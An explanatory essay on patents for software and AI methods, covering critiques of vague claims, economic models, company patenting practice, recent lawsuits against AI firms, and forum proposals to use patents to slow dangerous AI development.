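A developer who searches for relevant patents before writing code can still miss some. Stallman had a copy of a patent on "natural order recalculation", a way for a spreadsheet to decide which cells to update first. Its owner demanded 5% of the sales of every spreadsheet. The patent described a method for compiling formulas and did not use the word "spreadsheet", so a search for that word would have missed it. A search tool built on a language model might find such a patent today, because it can match meanings as well as words, but it still could not find unpublished applications or determine how a court will read an unclear claim.

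Bessen and Meurer regard these unclear boundaries as the main defect of software patents. Their book *Patent Failure*, as quoted by Econlib (2008), compares patents with land. Builders rarely put up an expensive building on someone else's land by mistake because they can check the deeds and commission a survey first, but software developers often can't do the equivalent. *A Generation of Software Patents* (Bessen, 2012) cites a software executive's estimate that checking one patent costs about $5,000. Linux's developers give it away, but at that price, checking the 283 patents in the Linux study would have cost $1.4 million.

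*What's wrong with software patents?* (2008), a blog post by Bessen and Meurer, gives an example of how broadly a patent claim can be interpreted. The company E-Data owned a patent on a kiosk for shops, with claims that referred to a "point of sale location". Many people took this to mean the place in a shop where the cash register used to stand. The Federal Circuit interpreted it as any place where someone might make an online purchase, so the patent covered a large part of internet commerce, which the inventor very probably had not intended.

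In *The Costs and Benefits of Patents to Innovators*, Bessen and Meurer (2008) also compared the cost of such disputes with the value of patents. They estimated the cost of being sued from the fall in a company's share price when someone filed a patent suit against it between 1984 and 1999. They estimated the value of patents from whether owners paid the fees to keep them in force and from how investors valued companies that held them. Outside chemicals and pharmaceuticals, they estimated that defending against lawsuits cost listed companies 13% of their research spending, while their patents were worth only 6% of it. Chemical and drug companies gained far more than they lost, and small listed companies gained a little.

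Ron Katznelson objected in a reply under the post that damages depend on sales and profits, so they should not be measured against research spending. But dividing both the costs and the benefits by sales would reduce them by the same proportion, leaving the costs at about twice the benefits. His doubts about the data are more serious. He pointed to a compilation of court awards that showed the total falling in the late 1990s, when Bessen and Meurer's figures showed costs rising steeply. Out-of-court settlements might explain the difference, but he thought this unlikely.

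Other defenders expected the problems to ease as examiners and judges became better at handling software. Bessen tested this in his 2012 article and found that the risk of litigation was still increasing. Most software companies also did without patents. In 2006, only 27% of those listed on American stock exchanges held any. However, a 2008 survey found that two-thirds of software start-ups with venture capital did, which could mean that investors value patents.

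Vague claims are as much a reason to write clearer software patents as to abolish them. Bessen and Meurer note that during the 1980s, when courts applied stricter eligibility tests, software patents led to lawsuits about as often as other patents did. But they admit having no clear rule for separating patentable software from abstract ideas, and they doubt that an exclusion would be enough. They also suggest stricter requirements for clarity and disclosing how an invention works.

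### Liability without copying

Patent law, unlike copyright law, has no general exception for independent creation, so a programmer who works out a method alone can still infringe. After the owner of an LZW patent began to threaten users, a programmer offered Stallman a better compression method of his own. A week before the release, Stallman read in the *New York Times* that someone else had just patented it, and he had to abandon the program. Such cases seem typical, since Bessen cites research finding that relatively little patent litigation involves direct copying.

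The rules also discourage people from reading patents. A court can impose higher damages on someone who infringed knowingly, so lawyers often advise programmers not to read patents. This undermines the public disclosure that is supposed to justify them.

With a broad exception for independent inventors, copiers could pretend to be inventors and courts would have to tell them apart. American law has only a narrow exception, which covers companies that were already using a method commercially at least a year before the patent owner applied, but not someone who finds the method later. Yet when several people reach the same idea at about the same time, the public would probably have got it without a patent, and rewarding the first of them achieves little.

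A developer can also try to prove that the invention was not new. The makers of XyWrite, a word processor, received a patent threat over a feature that expanded abbreviations as the user typed. Stallman's text editor, Emacs, had offered a similar feature since the late 1970s, and its manual later helped invalidate the patent. By then XyWrite's makers had sent their customers a version without the feature.

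A company can also petition the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent, without going to court. Gedlu and Mullin (2026) report in EFF's *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents* that the number of these petitions has fallen sharply. Patent owners filed more lawsuits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* link the increase to patent office policies that make patents harder to challenge.

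### When each invention builds on the last

Lotus 1-2-3 built on an earlier spreadsheet, VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, used a mathematical model to show that patents can reduce innovation in an industry that develops in this way. They assume the following:

- Two firms each decide whether to do research on the next invention, which can come only after the current one. Each invention is worth v to society.
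- A firm's research costs either c, with probability q, or nothing. Neither firm knows the other's cost.
- One firm working alone succeeds with probability p₁. If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds is p₂, which is higher because they take different approaches.
- Without patents, each firm can copy the other's invention for free, and competition leaves each with a share s of its value, at most half.
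- With patents, the owner captures the whole value, and nobody else may develop the next invention without a licence.

For example, suppose p₁ is 50%, p₂ is 75%, s is one half, q is 10% and c is $1 million. Suppose also that one firm is already doing research, and that the other would have to spend the $1 million to join in.

If there is only one invention to make, the second firm's research raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. This benefits society if 0.25 × v exceeds $1 million, which means v must exceed $4 million. Without patents, the firm receives only half the value of any success and could copy its rival for free, so it joins only if v exceeds $8 million. With patents, it has a 37.5% chance (half of 75%) of winning the whole prize, so it joins once v exceeds about $2.7 million. Firms therefore do somewhat too much research with patents and too little without them.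 Bessen and Maskin show that patents are better on balance in this case, as long as highly valuable inventions are not too rare.

In a sequence, each success also makes later inventions possible, so research is worthwhile at lower values of v. But once one firm has a patent, it decides whether its rival can take part. It can charge a high licence fee, which the rival will accept only if its research costs nothing, or lower the fee by c so that the rival will accept in either case. Lowering the fee pays only if

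q(p₂ − p₁)(v + W) > c

where W is what the owner expects to earn from later inventions. If each invention is worth $5 million, the left side comes to less than $500,000, so the owner charges the high fee. A rival with costs of $1 million then stays out, although society would gain from its research.

The table shows how much each invention must be worth for the second firm to spend $1 million on research. The figures come from Bessen and Maskin's formulas, using the illustrative numbers above.

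| | Best for society | With patents | Without patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single invention | $4 million | $2.7 million | $8 million |
| A sequence, once one firm has a patent if patents exist | $1.2 million | $11.1 million | $2.2 million |

In the model, a patent owner may fail to license research worth doing, even though it could take a share of the profits, because it does not know the rival's costs. If the owner expected those costs to be high almost every time, it would set a low fee, and having patents would again be better than having none. The firms could also promise in advance to license each other, but they would have to know of each other before the industry existed.

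The result also depends on copying being imperfect or slow enough to leave the inventor some profit, for example because competitors must first invest in specialised skills. If anyone could enter the market immediately and at no cost, inventors would need protection even when inventions build on one another. The model also leaves out any benefit from publishing inventions. Bessen and Maskin therefore reject only the idea that stronger protection is always better, and recommend rules that stop near-copies but leave room for improvements. In *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, Parra (2019) likewise concludes from a different model that overly protective patent rules slow innovation.

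### Patents on machine learning

Machine learning has advanced in much the same way as spreadsheets. The original transformer of 2017 combined attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and dropout, all of which researchers had published earlier. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network during training, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In a blog post that year, EFF pointed out that Google had a patent on dropout and could stop everyone else from using it until 2032. EFF warned that patents on such basic techniques could fragment and delay AI development.

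EFF's main target in that post was a patent owned by Hampton Creek, a maker of plant-based foods, on using machine learning to analyse proteins. EFF summarised the first claim as "do machine learning on this particular type of application". Further claims added standard methods one at a time, such as linear regression, clustering and decision trees, and EFF compared the result to the table of contents of an introductory textbook. It conceded that the claims were long and therefore easier to avoid, since an infringer has to match every element. It worried that companies would rush to patent ordinary machine learning in one field after another, and that trolls would then use these patents against start-ups.

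The Federal Circuit's 2025 *Recentive* decision answered much of this complaint by barring patents that merely apply known machine learning to new data. It does not cover patents on new training methods, which the American patent office has welcomed since *Desjardins*, and the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act could reopen the question. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), the hearing witness J. John Lee cited Bessen's estimate that lawsuits by trolls cost businesses nearly $30 billion a year by the time of *Alice*. Lee warned that such costs would probably return if Congress overturned *Alice*, partly because courts can usually decide an eligibility defence early in a case.

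### How open-source developers protect themselves

Open-source developers cannot wait for the law to change, so they have written protection against patent claims into their licences. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for AI software, everyone who contributes code also licenses any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the program. Anyone who sues, claiming that the program infringes a patent, loses the patent licences they received for the program. A laboratory that releases code for a training method under Apache 2.0 therefore gives up most of its ability to enforce its own patents against people who run that code, including people it considers dangerous.

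Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), the Free Software Foundation's main copyleft licence, contains a similar patent grant and forbids users to bring patent suits over the program. Someone who breaks this rule can lose the right to copy and distribute the program, whereas under Apache 2.0 they lose only their patent licences. If a company distributes a GPLv3 program and grants a patent licence to some of the recipients, the licence automatically extends to all of them.

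Licence terms bind only people who use or distribute the software, so some companies have formed wider alliances. IBM, Red Hat, Sony and others founded the Open Invention Network in 2005. Its members agree not to enforce their patents against a defined list of Linux-related programs. In return, they receive the same promise from other members and a licence to the network's own patents. The protection covers only programs on the list. Microsoft, once a leading opponent of Linux, joined in 2018.

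Schultz and Urban (2012), in *Protecting Open Innovation*, proposed going further with a Defensive Patent License. A company that adopts it offers all its patents free to everyone else who does the same. They wanted to overcome three reasons open-source communities avoid patents: expense, moral objections, and the danger that a patent acquired for defence will end up with an aggressive owner. The licence makes the promise legally binding, so a later buyer cannot use the patents against other participants, but few companies have adopted it.

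None of these arrangements offers much protection against an outside troll. A troll sells no products that could infringe a patent, so it doesn't risk a countersuit for infringement. It also has no reason to join an alliance or accept an open-source licence, so it isn't bound by their terms.

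## The case for patenting AI methods, and what AI companies do

Most supporters of patents on AI methods concede that patent trolls and vague claims do harm, but think better rules could fix both problems. They argue that without patents, companies would do less research and hide more of it, small inventors would have nothing to sell, and the United States would fall behind its rivals. The companies that build large language models are a good test of these arguments, because they spend heavily on research and can choose to patent each new method, publish it or keep it secret.

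### A reward for costly research

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million to find a better training method and earns an extra $4 million a year in profit while no one else has it. Once rivals copy the method, competition eliminates the extra profit. Ignoring interest, the laboratory needs a head start of two and a half years to recover its money. If rivals take three years to copy the method, the laboratory makes a profit without a patent. If they take six months, it earns back only $2 million and loses $8 million. A patent matters when research is expensive and imitation is quick, because it legally extends the head start.

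The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave temporary monopoly a larger role in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that competition from new products and methods matters more than price competition between old ones, and that firms take on long, risky projects more readily when they have some protection from imitators, such as patents. He compared these protections to a car's brakes, which allow people to drive faster.

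Kenneth Arrow, another economist, objected in 1962 that a firm with a monopoly gains less from a new invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the firm already earns. A company that makes its money from web search, for example, has less to gain than a newcomer from a chatbot that answers the same questions. Patents could therefore encourage a newcomer to invent something and then make that company slower to replace its own invention.

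Supporters of wider patent eligibility add that a reward works only if investors can count on it. A start-up has little to offer investors if its patent may be invalidated under *Alice* years later. In *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*, Osenga (2026) blames the justices for this uncertainty and asks Congress to fix it. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would try to do so.

### Disclosure in place of secrecy

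*OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the British law blog IPKat, rejects the idea that patenting conflicts with transparency about AI, since a patent, unlike a trade secret, is public. The argument is strongest for training methods, because they run on a company's own servers and outsiders may never learn of them any other way.

However, companies have the least reason to patent these methods, which weakens the argument. A company can keep them secret as long as its security holds and its staff don't disclose them, and a patent on them would be hard to enforce. It has more reason to patent a feature that every customer can see, because it can't keep the feature secret and can easily spot infringement, but the public learns little new from a patent on a visible feature.

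OpenAI's patents follow this pattern. By August 2024 it had nine US patents, and those that IPKat describes cover uses of language models, such as generating and editing text, images and code, or connecting a model to other software. They describe the models' architecture and training only in broad terms and need not include any code. PatentVest, a patent research firm, has found no OpenAI patent on a model's architecture, a pre-training recipe or an alignment method (a way of making a model behave as its developers intend). It found one that claims the automatic 50% discount OpenAI gives customers who reuse the same input.

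Supporters could answer that companies would patent more of their training methods if courts upheld such patents reliably. That may be true of methods that rivals are likely to discover soon. But a company with a method that nobody else is close to finding would still prefer to keep it secret, because a patent expires after 20 years.

### Inventors without a product

Small inventors face a difficulty that Arrow also described. A buyer won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the inventor has explained it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Filing a patent application first makes it safer for the inventor to explain the idea.

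The text-analysis company Semantic Engines is suing Microsoft for infringing three patents with its Copilot assistant. In 2007, the year the company applied for a patent on a way to search many documents, its founder, Dmitri Soubbotin, contacted Microsoft and set up a call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Copilot Targeted in Inventor’s AI Search Patent Suit* (2026). The call does not prove that Microsoft took anything from Semantic Engines, but without a patent the company would probably have no case. The reward can also be slow, since patents that date back to 2007 are close to expiry.

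Universities depend on patents even more. They don't sell products such as chatbots, so a head start over competitors doesn't help them, and their researchers want to publish, so they can't keep their methods secret. A patent is often the only way for them to collect money from a company that uses their work. Universities somewhat resemble patent trolls because they charge for patents without selling products, but they did the research behind those patents.

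### The contest between countries

Leaders of the American patent office often present AI patents as a matter of national strength. In the *Desjardins* decision, a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, warned that excluding AI inventions as a category from patent protection would endanger American leadership in AI. Quinn (2026) likewise argues in *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System* that a country that wants to lead in AI cannot treat patent policy as an afterthought.

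Charles Duan, a law professor at American University, thinks this argument overlooks that foreigners can own American patents. In 2020, foreign residents filed 56% of American patent applications and received 53% of the patents. International treaties require the United States to treat them like domestic applicants. An American patent does not apply to a Chinese company's work entirely within China, but a Chinese company can obtain American patents and enforce them against firms in the United States. In *Securing Patent Law*, Duan calls this the "offense" role of patents and considers it more important for national security than their use against foreign copying.

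One of his examples is Wyze, a start-up in Washington State that sold a robot vacuum cleaner on Amazon. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi held a patent that threatened the listing, and Wyze went to court to invalidate the patent. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, received 2,836 American patents in 2022 and had already sued T-Mobile and Verizon. Duan fears that a foreign government could coordinate such suits to tie up American developers of an important technology. Even weak patents would work, because a defendant must spend a lot of money before a court cancels them. A lawsuit can also force the defendant to hand over confidential technical documents.

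He sees little use in closing the system to foreigners. Other countries would retaliate, and a determined adversary could hide behind a shell company. He recommends stricter checks on patents before and after the office grants them, and more openness about who owns them.

Supporters of strong patents can partly answer this by pointing out that American companies can obtain patents in China too, so the asymmetry runs in both directions, though these companies must then rely on Chinese courts. Duan's examples also come from phones and household electronics, not AI models. Still, he shows that making AI patents easier to get would not favour American companies as such. In 2025 Samsung, a South Korean company, had the most American AI patent applications of any company.

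Patent counts are also a poor measure of which country is ahead. The USPTO itself found that tax breaks, targets and subsidies had contributed greatly to China's filings, and Duan cites a Bloomberg report that the owners of most Chinese patents abandon them soon after grant.

### How much AI companies patent

Patent offices around the world granted 107,279 AI-related patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to data from the company IFI Claims in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*. Large, established technology firms file the most applications. Samsung filed the most worldwide, followed by Huawei and Google. The table shows how many AI patent applications some of the best-known companies filed in the United States.

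| Company | US AI patent applications in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

Google filed about 25 times as many applications as OpenAI and almost 100 times as many as Anthropic, although all three build leading language models. The figures for the newer companies may be somewhat low because most applications stay unpublished for 18 months. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims told Axios that some AI companies hold "a few defensive patents" and others rely more on trade secrets.

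These numbers weaken the incentive argument. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars developing models, and a few dozen patent applications are unlikely to be the reason. They make money by selling access to models that they keep on their own servers, and by releasing each new model before competitors have matched the last. A rival that learns a training method also needs huge amounts of computing power to profit from it. This gives the inventor a protection that drug companies lack, because pills are cheap to copy.

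The age of these companies probably explains their few patent applications better than American courts' harsh treatment of software patents, which supporters want to fix and might blame for the low numbers. Samsung, Google and Microsoft file hundreds of applications under the same rules. Older companies with many products in many markets have more to lose from a patent suit, and more need of their own patents to respond with.

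The figures suggest that patents are not the main reason companies develop the most capable models. But they provide no evidence about small firms without a model of their own to sell, for which the incentive argument is more plausible.

### Dropout and the transformer

Google holds patents on two of the best-known methods in machine learning, dropout and the transformer. Dropout came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and received the US patent on dropout in 2016. Google's own researchers invented the transformer. The company filed its first patent application for it in May 2017, about three weeks before the researchers published their paper, and received the patent in 2019.

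Google has not given a public reason for either patent, but the timing of the transformer application suggests that it wanted to preserve the option of a patent before publishing the method. Publishing a method makes it prior art, even against its own inventor. In most of the world this happens immediately, while American law gives the inventor a year to apply. A company that wants its researchers to publish therefore has to file early or lose the chance to patent the method. Filing costs very little compared with the method's possible value, and the company can decide later how to use the patent.

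So far Google seems to hold the two patents for defence. It has not asserted either one in any publicly known lawsuit, although nearly every competitor uses transformers. In 2013 it promised not to sue open-source developers over a list of its patents unless they attacked first. Google does sometimes sue over patents on other products. For example, it sued the speaker company Sonos, though only after Sonos had sued it.

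Google has good reasons not to sue over its patents. If it sued Microsoft over transformers, Microsoft could search its own large portfolio for patents that Google's products infringe, and countersue. A lawsuit would also give the defendant a strong reason to challenge Google's patent. A court might then declare it invalid, and Google could no longer use it to threaten other companies.

The transformer patent may also be narrower than its fame suggests. Its main claim describes a network with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The 2017 paper used this design, which was intended mainly for translation, while OpenAI's GPT models use only a decoder. But Google later obtained related patents with different claims, so a developer could not safely rely on this difference.

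Google released its original transformer code in 2017 under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent licence for people who use that code. A company that wrote its own version from the paper doesn't have this licence. It relies on Google choosing not to enforce its patents, and Google could change its mind at any time before they expire in the late 2030s.

### OpenAI's promise to use patents only defensively

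OpenAI filed no patent applications of its own before mid-2022, according to PatentVest. The blog IPKat found that the patent office then granted some of OpenAI's applications in nine or ten months, when three to five years is common. OpenAI had taken the fastest route available, even though this meant the patents would not last as long. IPKat took this as a sign that OpenAI either intended to enforce its patents or wanted to be able to.

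The granted claims look broad but have limits. One covers a method in which a language model writes text from a user's instructions and edits it when the user gives new ones. The claim also requires further training of the model based on that text, so a rival that offered the same editing feature without training on the results would not infringe it.

OpenAI has since published a two-paragraph pledge, *Our approach to patents* (2025). It states OpenAI's commitment to "broad access, collaboration, and safety" and promises to "only use our patents defensively", but doesn't explain what defensive use means. The pledge clearly allows OpenAI to answer a patent suit with a countersuit. It might also let OpenAI use patents as bargaining chips to avoid paying for a licence, as a reader pointed out in a comment on an analysis by Dennis Crouch, a law professor at the University of Missouri.

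The promise protects another party only while that party meets several conditions. It must not "threaten or assert a claim" against OpenAI, start a proceeding, or help anyone else do these things. The text does not limit this to patent claims, so under a literal reading, a newspaper that sued OpenAI for training on its articles would lose the protection. Helping might include paying for another company's lawsuit or testifying in it.

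The last and broadest condition lets OpenAI withdraw its protection from anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A successful competitor harms OpenAI commercially, so a broad reading of the exception would remove most of the promised protection. A narrower reading would limit it to wrongs such as hacking or fraud. Because the promise's opening sentence mentions safety, OpenAI could also argue that the exception covers developers whose products endanger its users, but the wording would not cover products that endanger only other people.

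Crouch, in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, concludes that the pledge's undefined terms would let OpenAI enforce its patents aggressively while claiming to keep its word. He contrasts the pledge with IBM's 2005 pledge, which named 500 patents and was irrevocable. He also thinks OpenAI gave up little. At the time it had only a handful of patents, and one pending claim covered little more than using a language model to edit text as a user instructs. In his view, market leaders rarely need patents until competitors begin to catch up, and OpenAI probably protects its most valuable methods by keeping them secret.

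It's uncertain whether a court would hold OpenAI to the promise, which isn't an ordinary contract because nobody signed it or gave anything in return. In the United States, a company that OpenAI sued could argue equitable estoppel, a defence for someone who reasonably relied on a patent owner's misleading conduct and would be harmed if the owner enforced the patent. A vague promise makes it harder to show that the reliance was reasonable.

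In 2024 the English High Court examined a similar pledge by the vaccine maker Moderna, which had promised in 2020 not to enforce its patents on covid vaccines during the pandemic. Moderna narrowed the promise in March 2022, and the court allowed it to pursue Pfizer and BioNTech over vaccines they made after that date, even though the pandemic had not officially ended. OpenAI's pledge has no time limit and no terms on withdrawal, so OpenAI might be free to change it in the same way. The pledge also doesn't cover what happens if OpenAI sells its patents or goes bankrupt, whereas the Defensive Patent License was written to bind later owners.

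OpenAI's promise is untested so far. The patent consultancy Lumenci lists 57 patents that originated with OpenAI and reports no litigation over any of them.

### Patent suits over large models

On 20 July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in a federal court in Delaware. The foundation is a nonprofit, separate from the university, that licenses the university's inventions, according to Blake Brittain of Reuters. It accuses Anthropic of a "cavalier approach" to intellectual property and seeks damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. The suit became public a day after a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of their books.

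The two patents, numbers 10,019,470 and 10,095,718, come from professors at the university who build computing systems modelled on the brain. Much of their work concerns spiking neural networks, in which an artificial neuron sends out a short pulse only when its inputs push it past a threshold, and the timing of the pulses carries information. A transformer instead passes lists of numbers through one layer after another, without any pulses.

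The foundation therefore has to show that patents from this tradition cover Anthropic's products. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* reports that the complaint singles out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The allegedly infringing features include a system that schedules tasks in the background and another that consolidates the agent's memory. These sound like parts of the software around the language model, though the article takes the details from Bloomberg Law's reading of the complaint. The outcome will probably depend on how broadly the judge interprets the patents' claims. Anthropic had not yet responded in court when the article appeared, and a ruling on what a patent's claims mean usually takes more than a year in Delaware.

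The case is a fair test of the argument that patents reward universities. Ritti (2026), in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, notes that other patents often cite these two, but that the foundation had never enforced them before. She thinks the suit could lead other universities to look again at their old AI patents. If Anthropic did build on the professors' ideas, the foundation is asking for the payment that the patent system is meant to provide. If Anthropic's engineers worked independently, the company could be liable without having copied anything, which critics regard as one of the worst features of software patents.

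Several news reports called it the first patent suit against Anthropic. But GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*, a summary of a Delaware court file, lists Anthropic in an October 2025 case that also names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

On 12 November 2026, Flinn AI Technologies, a small Texas company, filed suits against Anthropic and OpenAI that come closer to the core of a language model. They concern attention, the operation by which a transformer determines which earlier words matter for the next one. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that Flinn objects to Anthropic's use of attention in training Claude. Both suits involve the same five patents, according to an analysis of the complaints that ChatGPT wrote and Hetzscholdt published in *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*. The patent office granted the patents in 2025, but the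 applications date back to August 2015 and January 2016.

These dates are before the 2017 transformer paper but after September 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a way of using attention in machine translation. Flinn's patents are valid only if they claim something new and not obvious given that earlier work. The gap of about ten years between application and grant may also matter, because American law lets an applicant keep a patent family alive and add new claims years later, provided the original text supports them. An inventor can therefore see what an industry has built and then write claims to match it.

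Other plaintiffs have sued over features of finished products. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations accuses OpenAI of infringing five patents. MITII also sued OpenAI, in a case that involved four patents and the Sora video app. According to PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI*, the court dismissed that suit with prejudice after 119 days, so MITII cannot bring the same claims again.

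None of these plaintiffs is a leading AI developer, so defensive patents are of little use against them. OpenAI's pledge doesn't help either, since it binds only OpenAI.

Lawsuits over AI patents are still rare. Alexis Cohen, a patent lawyer at Sidley Austin, counted more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in the class that includes neural networks and machine learning, up from 426 in 2008. Only 53 lawsuits filed that year involved patents in this class, she writes in Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). The great majority of such cases resolved by trial courts had ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a finding that the patent was invalid.

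Patent owners did better before the patent office's appeal board, where they won at least in part in more than half of cases. Most challenges there concern novelty and obviousness, so Bloomberg Government's figures suggest that eligibility is the bigger weakness of AI patents in court. Cohen nevertheless expects many more suits. Patent litigation over smartphones did not rise sharply until several years after the phones went on sale, and ChatGPT came out just four years ago.

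## Proposals to hold back dangerous AI with patents

A few people who fear advanced AI have suggested using patents to stop dangerous work or make developers accept conditions, whereas patent owners who sue AI companies generally want to be paid. The proposals appeared in forum discussions, an Oxford working paper and an article in *Science*, and no known lawsuit has tested any of them.

These proposals are attractive because they rely on an existing private right and need no new law. To pass one, a legislature would have to agree that AI is dangerous and define which systems the law covers, and the technology may have changed by then. A patent owner can already refuse a licence without giving a reason, and a court will hear an infringement case regardless of the government's view of AI. Calvin and Leung point out that a company with moral objections to autonomous weapons could already refuse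 to license its patents to their makers. *How to troll for good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the use of intellectual property to govern AI much faster than traditional legislation.

Patents are slow to obtain and enforce. An American application takes more than two years on average, and a lawsuit can take several more. Even an owner who wins may get only money. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2006, American judges have seldom ordered an infringer to stop when the owner makes no product of its own.

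### Patenting every route to general AI

The earliest of these proposals is a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before most researchers did. It appeared in the thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most of what a human mind can do. The thread seems to date from 2012, since its author mentions a recent $15 million investment in Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build AGI. The author feared that the deal would lead to another $450 million of similar projects over ten years, without strong incentives for safety, and asked for ideas.

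One reader suggested patenting every conceivable method of making an AGI, in every country that would allow it, and refusing to let anyone build a similar design until they could be sure it was safe. The same reader thought the plan might backfire, and posted it partly to warn anyone else who had the same idea. The comment lists several dangers:

- Governments that ignore patents, for instance to gain military power, could read them and learn from them.
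- Hackers would find out who had the most interesting designs to steal.
- Rivals would have to invent something better than the patented designs, which could speed up the race.
- Developers might switch to inferior designs that no patent covered, and these could be less safe.
- Law-abiding developers would drop out, so fewer of their systems would exist to counteract harmful ones.

The comment gets two legal points wrong. It gives the term of an American patent as 14 years instead of 20. Fourteen years was then the term for design patents, which protect only how a product looks. The reader had also heard that only the best of several designs qualifies for a patent. An invention can qualify even if it is worse than what already exists, so the activists could patent the inferior designs too, at extra cost.

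Patenting "every" method would be much harder. Nobody in 2012 could have written a claim that described the transformer, which appeared five years later. A fund that had patented all the approaches known in 2012 would have paid for many that never proved useful, and today's language models would probably infringe few of its patents.

The reader thought several other plans were better. One was an open-source project that would build AGI first and give it away, so that companies would see no profit in building a hasty version. Another member replied that if a small program could turn any laptop into a nuclear bomb, giving everyone a copy would be a poor defence. Patents and open source thus both entered this discussion as ways to take the profit out of a race between companies, patents by restricting access to the technology and open source by giving it to everyone.

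### Patent trolling to gain time

A later LessWrong question, *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, considered a narrower plan, asking whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, could slow the field by enforcing software patents aggressively. The author did not consider this sufficient or even desirable by itself, and imagined it as one tool on a "sliding scale of deterrence options".

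The answers were discouraging. Someone who worked in AI and held a few software patents wrote that a useful patent must be hard to work around, and that outsiders usually can't detect the methods that matter most for safety. A patent on a visible application, such as a self-driving car, would be easier to enforce, but MIRI had no particular advantage in predicting applications. They also expected a patent to bring in mostly licence fees, because completely blocking others from using a method would take years of litigation, which would end too late to matter if AI improved very quickly.

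*Patent Trolling to Save the World* (2025), another forum post, proposes a career as an "activist patent troll", an expert who invents a harmful but profitable technology before anyone else, patents it and sues to keep everyone from using it. The author argues that if an animal lover had patented the battery cage, factory farms could not have used it for twenty years. A nonprofit could also buy patents at a discount from altruistic inventors, who would first have to convince it that the invention was both profitable and harmful. The author admits to knowing almost nothing about patent law.

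The post's example from AI is FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that spends less time moving data in and out of a chip's slower memory. The author reasons that if an activist had held a patent on it, transformers would have been much slower, AI would have earned less money, and fewer researchers would have worked on dangerous capabilities.

How much time such a patent could gain depends on how far ahead the activist is. Suppose others would have made the same invention g years later, and everyone obeys the patent. The technology then arrives later by

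20 − g years

An activist who patents a dangerous method two years before others would have found it delays its use by 18 years. One who is 25 years ahead brings its use forward by five years, a danger acknowledged in the proposal. But the patent will not stop some developers, because they work in another country or in secret. They can read the application once the patent office publishes it, normally 18 months after filing, so they get the method early by the length of the activist's lead minus 18 months. With a lead of five years, the activist would hold up law-abiding American companies for 15 years and give developers beyond the patent's reach the method three and a half years early.

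The author also worried that a research exemption would protect academics. European countries have one, but Calvin and Leung write that the United States does not, so an activist could sue an American university. Another comment compared the plan to buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground, and a reply said that patents, unlike some mining rights, carry no duty to use them. That is true in the United States, but in India, which the post names as a promising place to block polluting technologies, the government can license a patent to others if the owner does not use it there.

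One reader was uncomfortable because the plan resembled gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous to study it. The author answered that such research would stop without grants, whereas somebody will invent a profitable technology anyway. This is a fair reply only if others are close to making the same invention.

Another reply pointed out that a patent publishes the invention, and that large technology companies have mainly protected themselves from patent suits by acquiring their own patents and exchanging licences. A campaign of lawsuits could therefore push AI laboratories to patent, and so reveal, methods that they now keep secret. This persuaded the author that activist trolling was not a productive strategy against AI risk, but the author still wondered about using it in animal welfare, chemistry and public health.

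The reply is less decisive than its author thought. A nonprofit with no products, like any patent troll, has nothing to fear from a countersuit, so a laboratory's own patents would not deter it. A laboratory could protect itself better by publishing a method so that nobody could patent it afterwards, but this would also reveal the method. The laboratory might instead become more secretive. In one future Calvin and Leung describe, companies publish less research for fear that someone else will build on it and reach a patent first, a concern they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Trolling could therefore either increase or reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge made public.

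The person who replied still rated patent trolling above most projects donors have funded to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But they thought it would be better to lobby the American and British governments to nationalise their AI laboratories, because a state programme could imprison people who shared its secrets. They wrote that either plan would gain only a little time.

### Filing ideas that nobody has tested

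An activist who has to invent dangerous methods to suppress them may do harm in the process. One reply to the 2025 post suggested avoiding this by patenting untested ideas "in a scattershot manner," because American law does not require inventors to build an invention or prove that it works. If a laboratory later had the same idea and made it work, the activist could sue without having done any research.

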